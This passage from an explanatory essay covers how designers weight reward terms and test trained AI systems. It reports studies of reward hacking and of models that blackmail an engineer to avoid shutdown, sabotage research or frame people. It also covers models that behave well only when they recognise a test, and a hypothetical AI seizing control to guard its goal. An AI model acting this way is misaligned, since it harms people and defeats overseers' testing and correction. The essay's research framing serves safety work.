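| Traffic (thousands) | −2.28 | −57.38 | −1.15 |
| COVID response | −12.26 | −29.57 | −10.24 |
| Insulin (thousands) | −72.6 | −599.0 | −47.6 |
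| Language model | 16.37 | 9.16 | 16.94 |
| Tomato game | 5.86 | 2.35 | 9.17 |

The last column comes from penalising the policy for moving away from the starting policy. It somewhat overstates how well this would work in practice, because the researchers tried several kinds and strengths of penalty and reported the one with the highest true reward. Designers who don't know the true reward couldn't choose the penalty that way.

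Laidlaw and colleagues also prove a lower limit on the change in true reward:

true gain ≥ (1/r) × (proxy gain − √((1 − r²) × χ²))

Both gains are measured in standard deviations of the starting policy's rewards, and r is the correlation between the proxy and the true reward under that policy. χ² (chi-squared) measures how far the new policy's mix of situations and actions has moved from the starting policy's. If the new policy keeps a share q of what the starting policy did, in the same proportions, and drops the rest, χ² is 1/q − 1.

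Suppose the correlation is 0.9 and proxy scores follow a bell curve. If training keeps the best-scoring half of the old behaviour, χ² is 1 and the proxy gain is 0.8, so the true reward must rise by at least (0.8 − 0.44)/0.9, or 0.4. If training keeps only the best-scoring 1 per cent, χ² is 99 and the proxy gain is 2.7, but under the formula the true reward could fall by as much as 1.8. It may still rise, but the tests no longer guarantee it. If the new policy does anything that the starting policy never did, the theorem gives no guarantee.

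A tester checking one dose at a time could easily have missed such a shift in the insulin simulation. The trained policy was only slightly more likely than the starting one to give a little less insulin at each step, but over time these small differences pushed the patient's glucose far outside the healthy range.

Designers can collect fresh answers from the policy as it changes and ask people to score them, rather than relying on scores for the starting model's answers. They should check long runs to the end as well as single actions. A falling correlation between a term and people's judgements is a warning, but a high correlation doesn't prove that the policy is safe. Pan and colleagues compared policies from the first 1 per cent of training with those that had the highest proxy reward, using 30 runs of each. The correlation was lower in the trained policies but still mostly high, even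 when the true reward had dropped.

### Passing the test without learning the lesson

*Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) reports that nearly all of the harmlessness training for Anthropic's Claude 4 consisted of ordinary chats. That was enough while people mainly used the models for chatting, but not in fictional dilemmas where the model could use tools such as email and had a chance to act unethically, for example by blackmailing an engineer who was about to shut it down.

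The obvious remedy was to train on more dilemmas like those in the test, so the researchers generated thousands, kept the transcripts in which the assistant behaved well, and trained Claude Sonnet 4 to imitate them. The table shows how often the model misbehaved across three tests, which covered blackmail, sabotaging research and framing someone for a crime.

| Extra training | Misbehaviour in the tests |
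|---|---|
| None | 22% |
| About 10,000 similar dilemmas, with good behaviour | 15% |
| Similar dilemmas, with answers that reason about ethics | About 3% |
| The same method with nearly three times the data | About 1% |

Training on test-like cases did not reduce misbehaviour on separate automated audits, which covered a wider range of situations. Claude Sonnet 4.5, a released model whose training included such cases, had a blackmail rate near zero, but in situations far from its training it still misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5, whose training didn't include test-like cases. A developer looking only at the test figures would wrongly conclude that the problem was almost solved.

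Another set of training data worked better. In it, a user faces an ethical dilemma and the assistant gives advice, so the assistant is never tempted. After training on 3 million tokens of this data, Claude Sonnet 4 did as well on the tests as it had with about 85 million tokens of test-like dilemmas, and it did better on the audits. Because the advice cases looked very different from the tests, the good test results were also stronger evidence that the model had learned something general.

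Most of these experiments trained the model on examples instead of rewards, though Kutasov and colleagues say they saw similar effects with reinforcement learning. They also tried selecting the training transcripts by their scores from the preference model that Anthropic used as a reward, and this worked even worse than the simple check for good behaviour. They think the preference model scored responses to such dilemmas poorly. If so, giving that reward more weight would have made training follow its scoring errors more closely.

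Audits therefore need to differ from the training cases in more than wording. If the diet assistant learned from chats about meals, its designers could audit it on medicines, money, and tasks where it acts without a user watching. Even a superficial detail can matter. In one test, Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved more when the story gave the AI a name other than Claude. Designers also need a new audit once they have used the old one to tune the weights, just as they need new test questions.

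Even a good audit covers only what its writers thought of. Kutasov and colleagues report that Opus 4.5 scored zero on the misbehaviour tests, but say their audits can't rule out situations in which the model would choose catastrophic action.

### Sudden changes in stronger models

Designers often test weights on a small model because it takes less compute and can do less damage. This is reasonable if a larger model behaves like a better version of the small one, but in 2022 experiments by Pan and colleagues, it often didn't. In four of the five cases where a flawed reward lowered the true reward, the true reward fell abruptly as the networks grew. They call this a phase transition. Past some size, the system switches to a different strategy, so results from smaller systems give little warning.

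One of the abrupt falls happened in a traffic simulation where the reward's only flaw was a wrong weight, which made the penalty for lane changes too small. Kinds of capability other than size also mattered. When the researchers let the simulated cars control their acceleration more precisely, the proxy reward stayed about the same and the true reward fell.

These were small networks in simulations, so the sizes at which they changed strategy say nothing about language models. But the mechanism is general. Suppose a shortcut earns a system c points, where c is its capability, and does harm that costs 4w points, where w is the weight on the harm term. The system takes the shortcut when

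c > 4w

When w is 1, systems with capabilities of 1, 2 and 3 all behave perfectly, but a system with a capability of 5 takes the shortcut. A tester who had seen only the first three results would have expected the fourth system to behave perfectly too.

Designers could have learned more by lowering w for each weak system until the shortcut appeared. They would have found boundaries of 0.25, 0.5 and 0.75 for the three systems. A straight line through those points predicts a boundary of 1.25 for a capability of 5, so a weight of 1 would be too low. This method causes failures on purpose, which is acceptable only while the systems are too weak to do serious harm.

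A real boundary might not follow a straight line, and it is easy to find a curve that fits results already seen. Designers should therefore write down which behaviours they expect to change, and at what weights, before they test the next model. If they predict a boundary of 1.0 for a capability of 4 and find 1.02, they have some reason to trust the theory for one more step. If they find 1.8, they don't understand what the weight does. Increasing capability in small steps makes it more likely that they discover this while the model is still too weak for the mistake to do harm. Even a record of accurate predictions can't rule out a strategy that first becomes possible in the next model.

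Another approach is to compare a new policy with one that people already trust. Pan and colleagues tested several automatic detectors that measured how differently the two policies would act in the same situations. They scored each detector by how often it would rate a random bad policy as more suspicious than a random acceptable one, so guessing gets 50 per cent. Scores ranged from 45 to 89 per cent, and every detector they reported scored below 60 on at least one task. On the two tasks with wrong weights, the best detectors scored 81 and 89 per cent, but those tasks had only 10 and 12 policies. The detectors might help people decide what to inspect first, but they aren't reliable enough for approving a release.

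### How OpenAI's goblins spread

When developers apply a reward only in certain conditions, a mistake in it can still spread beyond them. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes an example. One of the personalities users could choose for ChatGPT, called Nerdy, was playful and enthusiastic about knowledge. OpenAI trained the model for this personality with a reward for the right style. Through this reward, OpenAI unintentionally gave higher scores to metaphors about goblins, gremlins and other creatures.

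After the launch of GPT-5.1, ChatGPT's use of the word "goblin" rose by 175 per cent. This caused little concern at first, because one "goblin" in an answer does no harm. The habit grew in later models, and with GPT-5.4, OpenAI traced it to the Nerdy setting, which produced 2.5 per cent of ChatGPT's answers but 66.7 per cent of its uses of "goblin". The word was therefore about 78 times as common per answer with that setting as without it. OpenAI also compared pairs of outputs for the same task, and in 76.2 per cent of the datasets it checked, the Nerdy reward tended to favour outputs with creature words.

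The reward applied only when the model had the Nerdy instructions, but a third of the goblin mentions came from answers outside that setting. OpenAI tracked creature words during training with and without the instructions and found that they rose by nearly the same proportion in both cases.

OpenAI also describes how such a habit can reinforce itself. The reward makes goblins more common in the model's outputs, developers use some of those outputs as training examples, and the model becomes even more likely to mention goblins. The company found many goblins and gremlins in the training examples for GPT-5.5, along with raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons.

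A wrong weight can be hard to undo after training. Setting it to zero stops the reward from reinforcing a habit further, but doesn't remove the habit from a trained model or from text that earlier models wrote. In March 2026, OpenAI retired the Nerdy setting, filtered creature words out of its training data and removed the reward that had encouraged them. GPT-5.5 had already started training by then. It never had a Nerdy setting, yet it mentioned goblins more than GPT-5.4 did, and OpenAI had to add an instruction against them in its coding tool.

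OpenAI's evidence for the spread is fairly good because the company measured the words both during training and in use. The evidence doesn't show how much of the later increase came from reused outputs and how much from direct transfer. The case was unusually easy to investigate, since anyone can search for "goblin". A slight tendency to agree with users or to hide uncertainty could spread in the same way, but it would be harder to detect because there is no distinctive word to count.

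Designers can check whether a rewarded behaviour has spread by testing for it in settings where they did not reward it. After each further round of training, they can also rerun all the old tests and compare the new model's answers with those of both the previous version and a much older one. A habit that grows by 10 per cent with each version does not look alarming when consecutive versions are compared, but after ten versions it is about 2.6 times as common. Keeping a record of which model wrote which training examples would make the source of the habit easier to find.

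### Byrnes's dilemma about when to stop learning

Designers might stop a system's learning once it behaves well, so that further learning can't corrupt that behaviour, but Byrnes argues that this is dangerous too. He calls the problem the "visceral reaction updating dilemma" in *Notes on technical alignment via human-like social drives* and gives a longer version of the argument in *Perils of under- vs over-sculpting AGI desires*.

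His hypothetical brain-like AI has one process that learns how the world works and another that uses rewards to update what the AI wants. Similarly, a person who hears that Kampala is the capital of Uganda gains a belief but no new desire, while a person who enjoys a new hobby will want to do it again. Designers could switch off or limit the reward-based updates, but they can't switch off learning about the world without making the AI useless for difficult work.

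If the designers keep training the AI after deployment, its desires come to match the reward function more and more closely, including the function's mistakes. For example, if human feedback is part of the reward, the AI could discover that threatening people's families gets good feedback. New technology makes this worse by creating situations in which the function no longer rewards what its designers intended.

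If developers freeze an AI's desires, it keeps its learned reactions, but its understanding of the world continues to change, and so do the ideas that trigger those reactions. Suppose an AI learned to feel good about helpfulness from ordinary requests, and then has the chance to talk an unhappy religious fundamentalist out of their faith. Doing so fits some parts of its idea of helpfulness and conflicts with others. Byrnes expects a person in that position to think it over and keep consulting their social instincts. An AI with frozen desires and no such instincts might settle on an answer almost at random.

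It is also unclear when to stop training. Developers often stop early because a model tends to learn the main pattern before it learns the quirks of its data. Byrnes doubts that an AI's desires develop in this order. If an AI learns to seem honest before it learns to be honest, stopping early would produce an AI that has only learned to seem honest.

He is more interested in stopping some updates and allowing others. In his theory, the human brain updates its sense of what counts as a person only when the senses detect an actual person, so a friend's absence doesn't make people stop caring about them. A designer could try to build similar conditions into an AI, but nobody has confirmed that the brain works this way.

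A commenter on the longer article objected that models such as Claude already reason sensibly about somewhat unfamiliar moral questions, using intuitions from text and training. The commenter also thought that Byrnes overstates the role of instinct, because people lived alongside slavery for most of history without objecting, and culture later changed what they felt. If the commenter is right, an AI with frozen desires could still draw on much of human moral reasoning. Byrnes had anticipated part of this objection in a footnote, where he says that internet text is full of science fiction, so a strange scenario that a language model handles well may not be new to it.

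Byrnes instinctively finds both sides of the dilemma unacceptable, but if he had to choose, he would mostly let the updates continue. People already live with that risk, and a far-sighted AI might protect the values it cares about. He would also have the AI share ideas with researchers before it acts in the world, which would postpone some of the shifts but not all, because he thinks an AI could change its concepts severely just by doing philosophy.

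If designers are still training the AI on the rewards after deployment, they need to keep testing for new ways it could exploit them. If training has stopped, they need to keep checking whether the reactions it learned still make sense in new cases, and changing the reward weights won't correct its behavior unless they resume training.

### Models that recognise a test

All of these checks depend on a model behaving in a test as it would elsewhere. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly et al., 2026), a report from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), found that an Anthropic model often concluded, for invalid reasons, that people its actions targeted were simulated as part of a test.

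A model that believes it is being tested may behave better because it thinks someone is watching, or worse because it thinks nobody real can get hurt. Such beliefs also make improvement hard to interpret. According to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026), AISI and Anthropic disagree about whether newer models behaved better because of improved training or because they noticed the test.

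Suppose a model always behaves well when it recognises a test, and it recognises nine tests in ten. If it passes 3,000 tests without a failure, only 300 of them are evidence of how it normally behaves, so the 3/n bound on its failure rate is 1 per cent instead of 0.1 per cent. If it recognises every test, no number of tests can show how it behaves when it doesn't think it is being tested. As with the two terms that always coincided, the results can't distinguish "behaves well" from "behaves well in tests".

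The natural response is to make tests more realistic. Souly and colleagues (2026), in *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, built a testing set-up and found that none of the models they tested could reliably tell its records from those of real deployment. This is encouraging, but each new model has to be checked again, because a stronger one may notice clues that earlier ones missed. The paper lists models' awareness of being tested and the range of scenarios among its limitations.

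Designers can also run the same request with and without an obvious sign of testing. If the model behaves well only when the sign is present, its good scores on that version deserve little trust. If it behaves equally well on both, that is some evidence of consistency, though it may have recognised both as tests.

### What staged release can and cannot test

Only real use is sure to resemble deployment, so developers can release a system in stages. They might start with monitored use by their own staff, then add a small share of customers, and give the system more permissions only after each stage goes well. The Institute for Security and Technology's *What Anthropic’s Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk* argues for moving toward staged release. Anthropic had introduced a 24-hour review before wider internal use of its Mythos Preview model, but the most worrying behaviours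 appeared only later, during monitored internal use. Long tasks on networked computers were hard to test thoroughly in a day.

Releasing a system in stages is a good way to find rare, recoverable failures. Suppose a system fails once in a million conversations and would have 500 million conversations a week at full release. A stage with 1 per cent of that traffic would have 5 million, so developers can expect about five failures a week, with a 99 per cent chance of at least one. If their monitoring detects the failure, they can correct the weights before the system takes on the other 495 million conversations a week.

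If each failure is catastrophic, the same arithmetic means that the small stage would very probably cause a catastrophe. Limiting the stage to 10,000 conversations cuts that chance to 1 per cent, but a clean result is then almost no evidence against a failure rate of one in a million.

Some dangerous options don't exist at a small scale. An assistant with 1,000 users can't sway an election, and an agent that controls one company's servers can't shut down a country's power grid. If a set of weights favours such an action only when it would succeed, the system can behave well at every early stage, because its first opportunity comes at full release or when it gains a new permission.

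Designers can simulate the opportunity, but if the model can tell the simulation from the real thing, its good behaviour may not carry over. Giving it the real opportunity would show how it behaves, but would also take the risk that the test was supposed to prevent. Designers also can't simulate an option that nobody has thought of, such as one that depends on a technology the AI has yet to invent. They don't know how their reward terms would score such an option, so they can't work out which weights would favour it.

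Designers can still test related behaviour, such as whether the system respects limits when breaking them would do little harm. But predicting from those results what it would do with a catastrophic option requires a theory of why the two cases are alike, and no test short of giving it the real option can fully check that theory. Until they trust such a theory, designers can withhold the option, for instance by denying the system internet access or control of critical equipment.

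## Ways to set weights with less trial and error

Researchers have proposed methods that start from something designers may know better than a weight, such as how many harmful answers they would accept. With these methods, designers don't have to find every weight by training a system and waiting for something to go wrong.

| Approach | What the designers supply | What happens to the weights |
|---|---|---|
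| Inferring the weights | Weights that work in situations they have checked | An algorithm works out which other weights would fit equally well |
| Setting limits | The most they will accept of each harm | Training adjusts the weights until the harm is within the limit |
| Reshaping the terms | A target or a curve for each term | Their exact values may matter less |
| Combining policies | A separate reward for each policy | Developers choose them after training |

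### Treating the designers' weights as evidence

An engineer who sets a robot's reward weights for driving on grass and dirt may never have thought about lava. *Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) argues that the robot should allow for this. The method treats the weights as evidence of what the engineer wants, but only for the kinds of situation the engineer had in mind.

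The algorithm starts with a set of candidates for the true weights. For each candidate, it calculates how likely the engineer would have been to write the actual weights if that candidate were true:

P(written weights | candidate) ∝ exp(βV)

V is the candidate's score for the resulting behaviour in the training environment, and β is the engineer's assumed skill. Bayes' rule then gives the probability of each candidate.

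Suppose the robot loses 1 point per step. In training, it can take six steps across three grass cells or eight steps around them, and the written weights send it around. If the true penalty for grass is 1 point per cell, going around is better by 1 point (−8 to −9). If the true penalty is zero, going around is worse by 2 points. With β at 1 and only these two routes to choose from, the engineer would send the robot around with probability 1/(1 + e⁻¹) = 0.73 in the first case and 1/(1 + e²) = 0.12 in the second. If the two penalties were equally likely beforehand, the probability that grass is bad is now 86 per cent. With β at 3, it is 99.7 per cent.

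The training environment contained no lava, so every candidate for the lava weight leads to the same behaviour there and keeps its original probability. Suppose the candidates are −10, 0 and +10 points per cell, all equally likely. After release, the robot must choose between a six-step path that crosses two lava cells and a ten-step path around them.

| Weight on lava | Across the lava | Around it |
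|---|---|---|
| −10 | −26 | −10 |
| 0 | −6 | −10 |
| +10 | +14 | −10 |
| Average | −6 | −10 |
| Worst case | **−26** | **−10** |

A robot that maximises average reward drives across, because the good and bad possibilities cancel out. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues instead have the robot choose the route with the best worst case, so it drives around.

"Inverse Reward Design" tested its method on small maps. The training maps were 70 per cent dirt and 30 per cent grass, and the test maps were 5 per cent lava. Robots that used inverse reward design drove into lava less often than robots that took the written reward literally. In another test, the robot had two sensors that had always agreed in training, but one now mistook lava for the target. The cautious robot, which used inverse reward design, went to a target that both sensors recognised. The same problem arises with an assistant whose scores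 for pleasing users and solving their problems coincided in every test.

A harder version replaced the robot's lava detector with 50 numbers describing each cell. When the reward depended directly on those numbers, the method worked about as well as it had with the detector. It did much worse when a classifier first labelled each cell as dirt, grass or target, because the classifier could label lava as a target. The robot's caution therefore depends on its reward using inputs that still distinguish unfamiliar things from familiar ones.

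The robot would also avoid a pot of gold that it had never seen, for the same reason that it avoids lava. *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (2026) faces an extreme form of this problem. It considers every reward that has a given correlation with the proxy under a starting policy, and looks for the worst one. The correlation doesn't constrain the reward for actions that the starting policy never takes, so the worst case can be arbitrarily bad. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues expect the robot will need to ask its designers follow-up questions, which would let it learn that gold is good.

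Designers still have to choose the candidate weights, and the method can't be expected to work unless at least one candidate is close to the true weights. They also have to choose a baseline for measuring the worst case. If staying put scores zero under every candidate, the robot moves only when it finds a route that scores above zero even in the worst case. *Risk-averse Batch Active Inverse Reward Design* (2023) lists several ways to be cautious, such as taking the worst case separately for each state or once for a whole route.

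Finally, the method corrects for situations that the designers didn't consider, but not for bad judgement in the situations they did consider. *Active Inverse Reward Design* (2018) explains that the method assumes the written reward leads to nearly the best behaviour in training. If the designers mistook flattery for helpfulness, they would pass that mistake on to the algorithm.

### Choosing weights for one environment at a time

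*Simplifying Reward Design through Divide-and-Conquer* (Ratner, Hadfield-Menell and Dragan, 2018) uses the same kind of inference to make the original weights easier to choose. Designers normally look for one set of weights that works in every environment, and a change that fixes one environment often breaks another. In independent reward design, designers choose weights for each environment separately. The algorithm then multiplies the probabilities from all the environments to find weights that fit all of the designers' choices.

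The simulated arm in Selder and colleagues' experiments shows why this could help. A designer considering each task alone might choose a bonus weight of 8 for pressing buttons and 0.25 for following a target. Neither weight works for both tasks, but any weight between 0.5 and 1 does, so the inference should favour that range.

Ratner and colleagues tested the method with 30 people who set weights for a grid world and 60 who set them for a robot arm. The arm had to move around a home without getting too close to a person's head or body, a vase or a table. Everyone tried both methods. When people set separate weights for each environment, they took 51.4 per cent less time on average, and the resulting behaviour had 69.8 per cent less regret (the true reward lost through imperfect behaviour) in new environments.

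Some of that gain could have come from the inference rather than from splitting up the problem. To check, the researchers applied the inference to the weights that people had chosen for all the environments at once. This improved those weights, but the weights chosen separately still did better.

The advantage was clearest when each environment contained three or four of the five types of terrain. With only two types, the trade-off was easy under either method, and with all five, people had to balance everything at once anyway. The method saved a significant amount of time with five environments, but not with three, seven or nine.

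If nearly any weights produce the right behaviour in an environment, people find suitable ones quickly, but their choice barely narrows down the candidates. Regret in new environments was higher when the ranges of acceptable weights were wide.

The researchers showed the participants the path the robot should take, an advantage most designers lack. The participants could also move a slider and quickly see the new path. Someone setting weights for a language model might need a training run for every change, and would have to decide what a good answer looked like.

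The new environments rearranged familiar features, so the distribution shift was mild. If a feature is missing from all the training environments, the designers' choices contain no evidence about its weight. Ratner and colleagues also had the robot maximise average reward over the candidates, which would send it across the lava in the earlier example. They note that designers could use cautious planning instead.

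### Replacing a weight with a limit

It may be easier to decide how many harmful answers are acceptable than to decide how many points each one should cost. In constrained training, designers set a limit on the harm, and the system maximises its other rewards within that limit. The usual algorithm gives the harm a temporary weight λ, called a Lagrange multiplier, and trains on

R = reward − λ × cost

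After each round of training, it adjusts the multiplier:

λ ← max(0, λ + η(cost − limit))

Here η controls the size of the adjustment. The multiplier rises when the cost is above the limit and falls when the cost is below it, but never drops below zero.

Suppose 5 per cent of an assistant's answers are harmful when λ is 0, and each increase of 1 in λ lowers that rate by 2 percentage points. The designers set the limit at 1 per cent and η at 0.25.

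| Round | λ | Harmful answers | Change in λ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 5% | +1 |
| 2 | 1 | 3% | +0.5 |
| 3 | 1.5 | 2% | +0.25 |
| 4 | 1.75 | 1.5% | +0.125 |

The multiplier approaches 2, the value at which exactly 1 per cent of answers are harmful, without the designers having to work out that value. With an η of 0.75, λ would overshoot before settling, going from 0 to 3, then to 2.25 and 1.875.

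A limit is also easier to discuss than a weight. Designers of a self-driving car who accept one crash per million kilometres could enter that rate as the limit, without working out the penalty for a crash. If they later switch to another learning algorithm, the multiplier, unlike a fixed weight, can adjust to it.

### Limits in language models

In 2023, Moskovitz and colleagues applied this idea to language models that learn from several reward models. They set a threshold for each reward and adjusted the weights during training to reduce overoptimisation, according to *Constrained Group Relative Policy Optimization* (Girgis, de Schaetzen and colleagues, 2026).

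Someone still has to find the threshold. One way, used in *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization* (2025), is to train models to maximise a reward model without any penalty for drift, then plot the scores against those of a better "gold" reward model. This locates the peak in the gold score only by training past it, which isn't always safe.

Another early method, Safe RLHF, trains one model to predict which answers people find helpful and another to predict which they find harmful. It then maximises helpfulness while keeping average harm below a limit. *Stepwise Alignment for Constrained Language Model Policy Optimization* (2024) calls this more complex and less stable than ordinary training from human feedback, because Safe RLHF has to adjust the language model and the multiplier at the same time.

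A multiplier that grows too large can make training unstable. According to *Direct Behavior Specification via Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2021), a multiplier can grow this large when a system takes a long time to discover how to satisfy a limit. The paper addresses this by rescaling the weight on the main reward and all the multipliers so that they add up to 1.

Girgis and colleagues adopted this rescaling and found a further problem. GRPO divides the total reward by its standard deviation, so raising the weight of one term lowers the effective weights of the others. Suppose a reward and two costs are uncorrelated, and each has a standard deviation of 0.5 and a weight of 1. The total has a standard deviation of 0.87, so each term has an effective weight of 0.5/0.87 = 0.58. If the weight of the first cost rises to 5, the total's standard deviation rises to 2.6, and the effective weights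 of the reward and the second cost fall to 0.19. Girgis and colleagues avoid this by scaling each term separately before adding them.

The method also expresses every limit as a rate. In the simplest test, a robot crossed a grid with lava on a fifth of its tiles and a battery that could run low, with a limit of 1 per cent each for lava and low battery. In this test, as well as in a driving benchmark and a maths task, the method kept to its limits better than the alternatives and did the main task at least as well. *SafeDojo* (2026) applies a similar method to robots that follow spoken or written instructions, because results with a fixed penalty would depend heavily on a hand-chosen weight.

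Limits don't remove every weight. *Provable Last-Iterate Convergence for Multi-Objective Safe LLM Alignment via Optimistic Primal-Dual* (2026), for example, sets limits on some terms and uses ordinary weights for the rest. If the designers of the diet assistant set a limit on harm, they would still have to decide how much pleasing the user should count against solving the problem.

### What a limit on average harm allows

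*Constrained Reinforcement Learning Using Successor Representations* (2026) explains that the multiplier method will reach the best policy within the limits, given infinite data. But the limit usually applies to an average. Designers who required an average caution score of 0.45 could meet it by using the bold assistant for 55 per cent of conversations and the timid one for the rest. More than half the users would then get reckless advice.

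*Certifiable Safe RLHF* (2025) makes the related objection that the multiplier method may guarantee good results only for an average of the policies it produces during training, and developers can't simply average the parameters of large models. It proposes a fixed penalty that applies only when the expected cost is above the limit. *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (2026) mentions two methods from other researchers that replace the constraint on average cost. One requires high confidence that the model is within its limit, and the other constrains the whole distribution of harm.

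The update rule responds only to failures that have already happened, which is a weakness when errors can be catastrophic. If no harmful answers occur in training, the measured harm is 0 and the multiplier falls. In the earlier example, it would drop from 2 to 0 in eight rounds. If the multiplier had been preventing the harm, the harm will return and the multiplier will rise again. That is fine when the failure is a bad diet plan, but if the first failure is catastrophic, the correction comes too late. Designers could set a minimum for the multiplier, but that minimum is itself a weight they would have to choose.

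A limit is also only as reliable as the measurement of the quantity it limits. If the harm scorer misses half of all harmful answers, a measured rate of 1 per cent means a real rate of 2 per cent.

Distribution shift can make a model exceed a limit that it met throughout training. Suppose users ask riskier questions after release, so that 8 per cent of answers would be harmful at a λ of 0. If λ has the same effect as before, a model trained with a λ of 2 will give harmful answers 4 per cent of the time. Meeting the limit would require a λ of 3.5, and λ can rise to that value only if training continues. Girgis and colleagues say that their method is meant for environments that don't change, and suggest that inverse reward design is more useful in those that do.

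### Changing the shape of a term

In a weighted sum, the tenth point on a term is worth as much as the first. Roland Pihlakas, an independent AI safety researcher, thinks this encourages systems to push one objective to an extreme. *BioBlue* (Pihlakas and Kuriakose, 2025) recommends two alternatives, one from biology and one from economics.

A homeostatic reward peaks at a target level. A simple version is −(x − target)². If a room should be at 20 degrees, the score is −1 at 19 or 21 degrees and −25 at 15 or 25. A reward with diminishing returns, such as a logarithm, suits things like money, where more may always be better but each extra unit matters less.

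Suppose a system can score (9, 1) or (5, 5) on two terms. A plain sum gives 10 for both. With logarithms, the totals are

ln 9 + ln 1 = 2.20

ln 5 + ln 5 = 3.22

so the balanced result wins. The curve also widens the acceptable range of the weights. If (1, 9) is possible too, a weighted sum never favours (5, 5) outright, and any weight on the first term other than 1 makes one of the extremes win. With logarithms, (5, 5) wins for any weight on the first term between 0.37 and 2.74.

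Curves can also give the balanced assistant the highest score, which no weighted sum can do. With square roots, it scores 2 × √0.45 = 1.34, and the bold and timid assistants score 1 each. But designers have to apply the curve to each answer's reward scores. If they apply it to scores averaged over many conversations, an even mixture of the bold and timid assistants gets the highest score, 2 × √0.5 = 1.41.

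### Tests of SFELLA

Smith, Klassert and Pihlakas (2022), in *Using soft maximin for risk averse multi-objective decision-making*, tested several such curves. The best overall was split-function exp-log loss aversion, or SFELLA:

f(x) = ln(x + 1) if x is positive

f(x) = 1 − e⁻ˣ otherwise

Each further gain adds less to the score, while the penalty for a loss grows quickly with its size. A loss of 1 scores −1.72, and offsetting it takes a gain of 4.6 on another term. A loss of 3 scores −19.1, and offsetting it would take a gain of about 194 million.

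The researchers used four small simulations in which an agent had to finish a task without side effects. In Doors, for example, the agent could take a short cut but was supposed to close the doors behind it. In Sokoban, it had to move a box without getting it stuck in a corner. The agent received one score for the task and another for side effects, and the researchers judged it by a third score that it never received. They compared SFELLA with a plain sum and with a threshold method, which puts side effects first until they reach an acceptable level and then maximises the task score. These were the final results:

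| Task | Plain sum | SFELLA | Threshold method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Breakable bottles | 27.4 | 36.0 | 36.0 |
| Unbreakable bottles | 43.7 | 43.6 | 43.6 |
| Doors | 25.0 | 43.0 | 43.0 |
| Sokoban | −4.0 | 4.4 | 40.0 |

SFELLA performed better than the threshold method during training on every task except Sokoban, where it failed badly. Learning with fewer mistakes matters if an agent has to learn in the real world.

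Smith and colleagues also multiplied the side-effect score by 0.01, 0.1, 10 and 100, which amounts to changing its weight. For three of the tasks, their results show how large the multiplier had to be before the trained agent reached its best final score, or came within 1 per cent of it:

| Task | Plain sum | SFELLA |
|---|---|---|
| Breakable bottles | 10 | 1 |
| Doors | 10 | 0.1 |
| Sokoban | 100 | 10 |

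With SFELLA, a weight 10 to 100 times smaller was enough, so designers had more room for error, though they still had to choose a weight. But the plain sum did just as well once the weight was high enough. With a multiplier of 100, the plain sum reached or nearly reached the best score on all four tasks, while SFELLA fell to 39.4 on unbreakable bottles.

The evidence that SFELLA outperforms the threshold method is more mixed. Smith and colleagues predicted that SFELLA would cope better with changes of scale. By their count, it did better during training in five of the 16 cases where they rescaled the side-effect score, and worse in two.

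### Targets and curves are parameters too

A fair objection is that this approach replaces one set of numbers with another. A plain sum of five terms has four free weights. Giving each term a target as well makes nine numbers to choose, and a bad target can do as much damage as a bad weight.

The scale of each term also matters. On SFELLA's curve, a loss of 0.3 scores −0.35, but the same loss measured in units a tenth of the size is a loss of 3 and scores −19.1. Smith and colleagues designed the curve for scores mostly between −3 and 3, but scores in their simulations often fell far outside that range. They suggest multiplying each term by a constant before applying the curve, which again means choosing a number for every term.

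The choice of curve can also change behaviour. In another simulation, an agent had to collect food and water and could also collect gold. SFELLA was compared with an older curve, MORE, which also punishes losses heavily but gives almost no credit for large gains. When gold was worth 16 times as much as food, the SFELLA agent spent 258 of its last 5,000 steps collecting gold, and the MORE agent spent 40. Designers would have to decide which behaviour they wanted.

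People often know what target they want better than they know what weights to set. Most people could say what temperature they like, but few could say how many points a degree is worth compared with a unit of electricity. However, a target can become outdated. A heating system that learned to aim for 20 degrees would keep doing so after someone who needed it warmer moved in.

Diminishing returns offer some protection when a system finds a loophole after release. If the loophole is worth 1,000 points, a system trained on a plain sum would accept a loss of up to 1,000 on another term to get it. SFELLA turns the 1,000 points into 6.9, which offsets a loss of only about 2.1. That is a large improvement, but a loss of 2.1 could still be harmful, depending on what the term measures.

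A modest target doesn't guarantee modest behaviour either. An AI that wants exactly 100 paperclips and has 100 could still try to become more certain of the number by counting them again, guarding them or gaining control over anyone who might take one. Other reward terms could penalise those efforts enough to deter them, but only if the designers had included suitable ones. With many terms, though, every action may score badly on at least one, and the agent may do nothing. Smith and colleagues suggest that it should then ask a human for help.

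### How language models handled targets and curves

Pihlakas and Kuriakose tested whether language models could keep several objectives balanced when instructed to. They used two models from 2024, Claude 3.5 Haiku and GPT-4o mini, in four text simulations of 100 rounds each. After every round, the model received a separate score for each objective, along with the full history.

Both models usually kept one quantity near a target. With two quantities, they sometimes began well and then pushed one far past its target. In round 99 of one run, GPT-4o mini added 325 units to a quantity that was already almost 11,000 above its target of 100.

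In another simulation, the model divided up to 10 units a round between two objectives with logarithmic rewards. In one run, Claude 3.5 Haiku divided them fairly evenly at first, but from round 11 it gave everything to the first objective and finished with totals of 1,076 and 154. An even split of 615 each would have earned about 83 more points from the logarithmic rewards and avoided a growing penalty for imbalance. When the researchers added a hint about balance to the instructions, the models did better but still sometimes failed.

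The paper gives no overall failure rates, and some runs went well from start to finish. Both models are also far less capable than current ones, so the results are weak evidence about what a current model would do.

The experiment also doesn't test whether training on curved rewards helps, because the models only read the scores and received no training on these tasks. Pihlakas and Kuriakose suggest that developers may have caused the problem by adding up rewards linearly in training, and that curved rewards might prevent it. But this is one of several hypotheses they offer. Another is that the models tend to copy their own earlier moves.

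### Combining policies after training

Developers could also postpone choosing the weights. In *Don't Mix Rewards, Mix Policies*, Liang, Zhong and colleagues (2026) train a separate policy for each reward and combine the policies when the model answers, a method they call PRISM.

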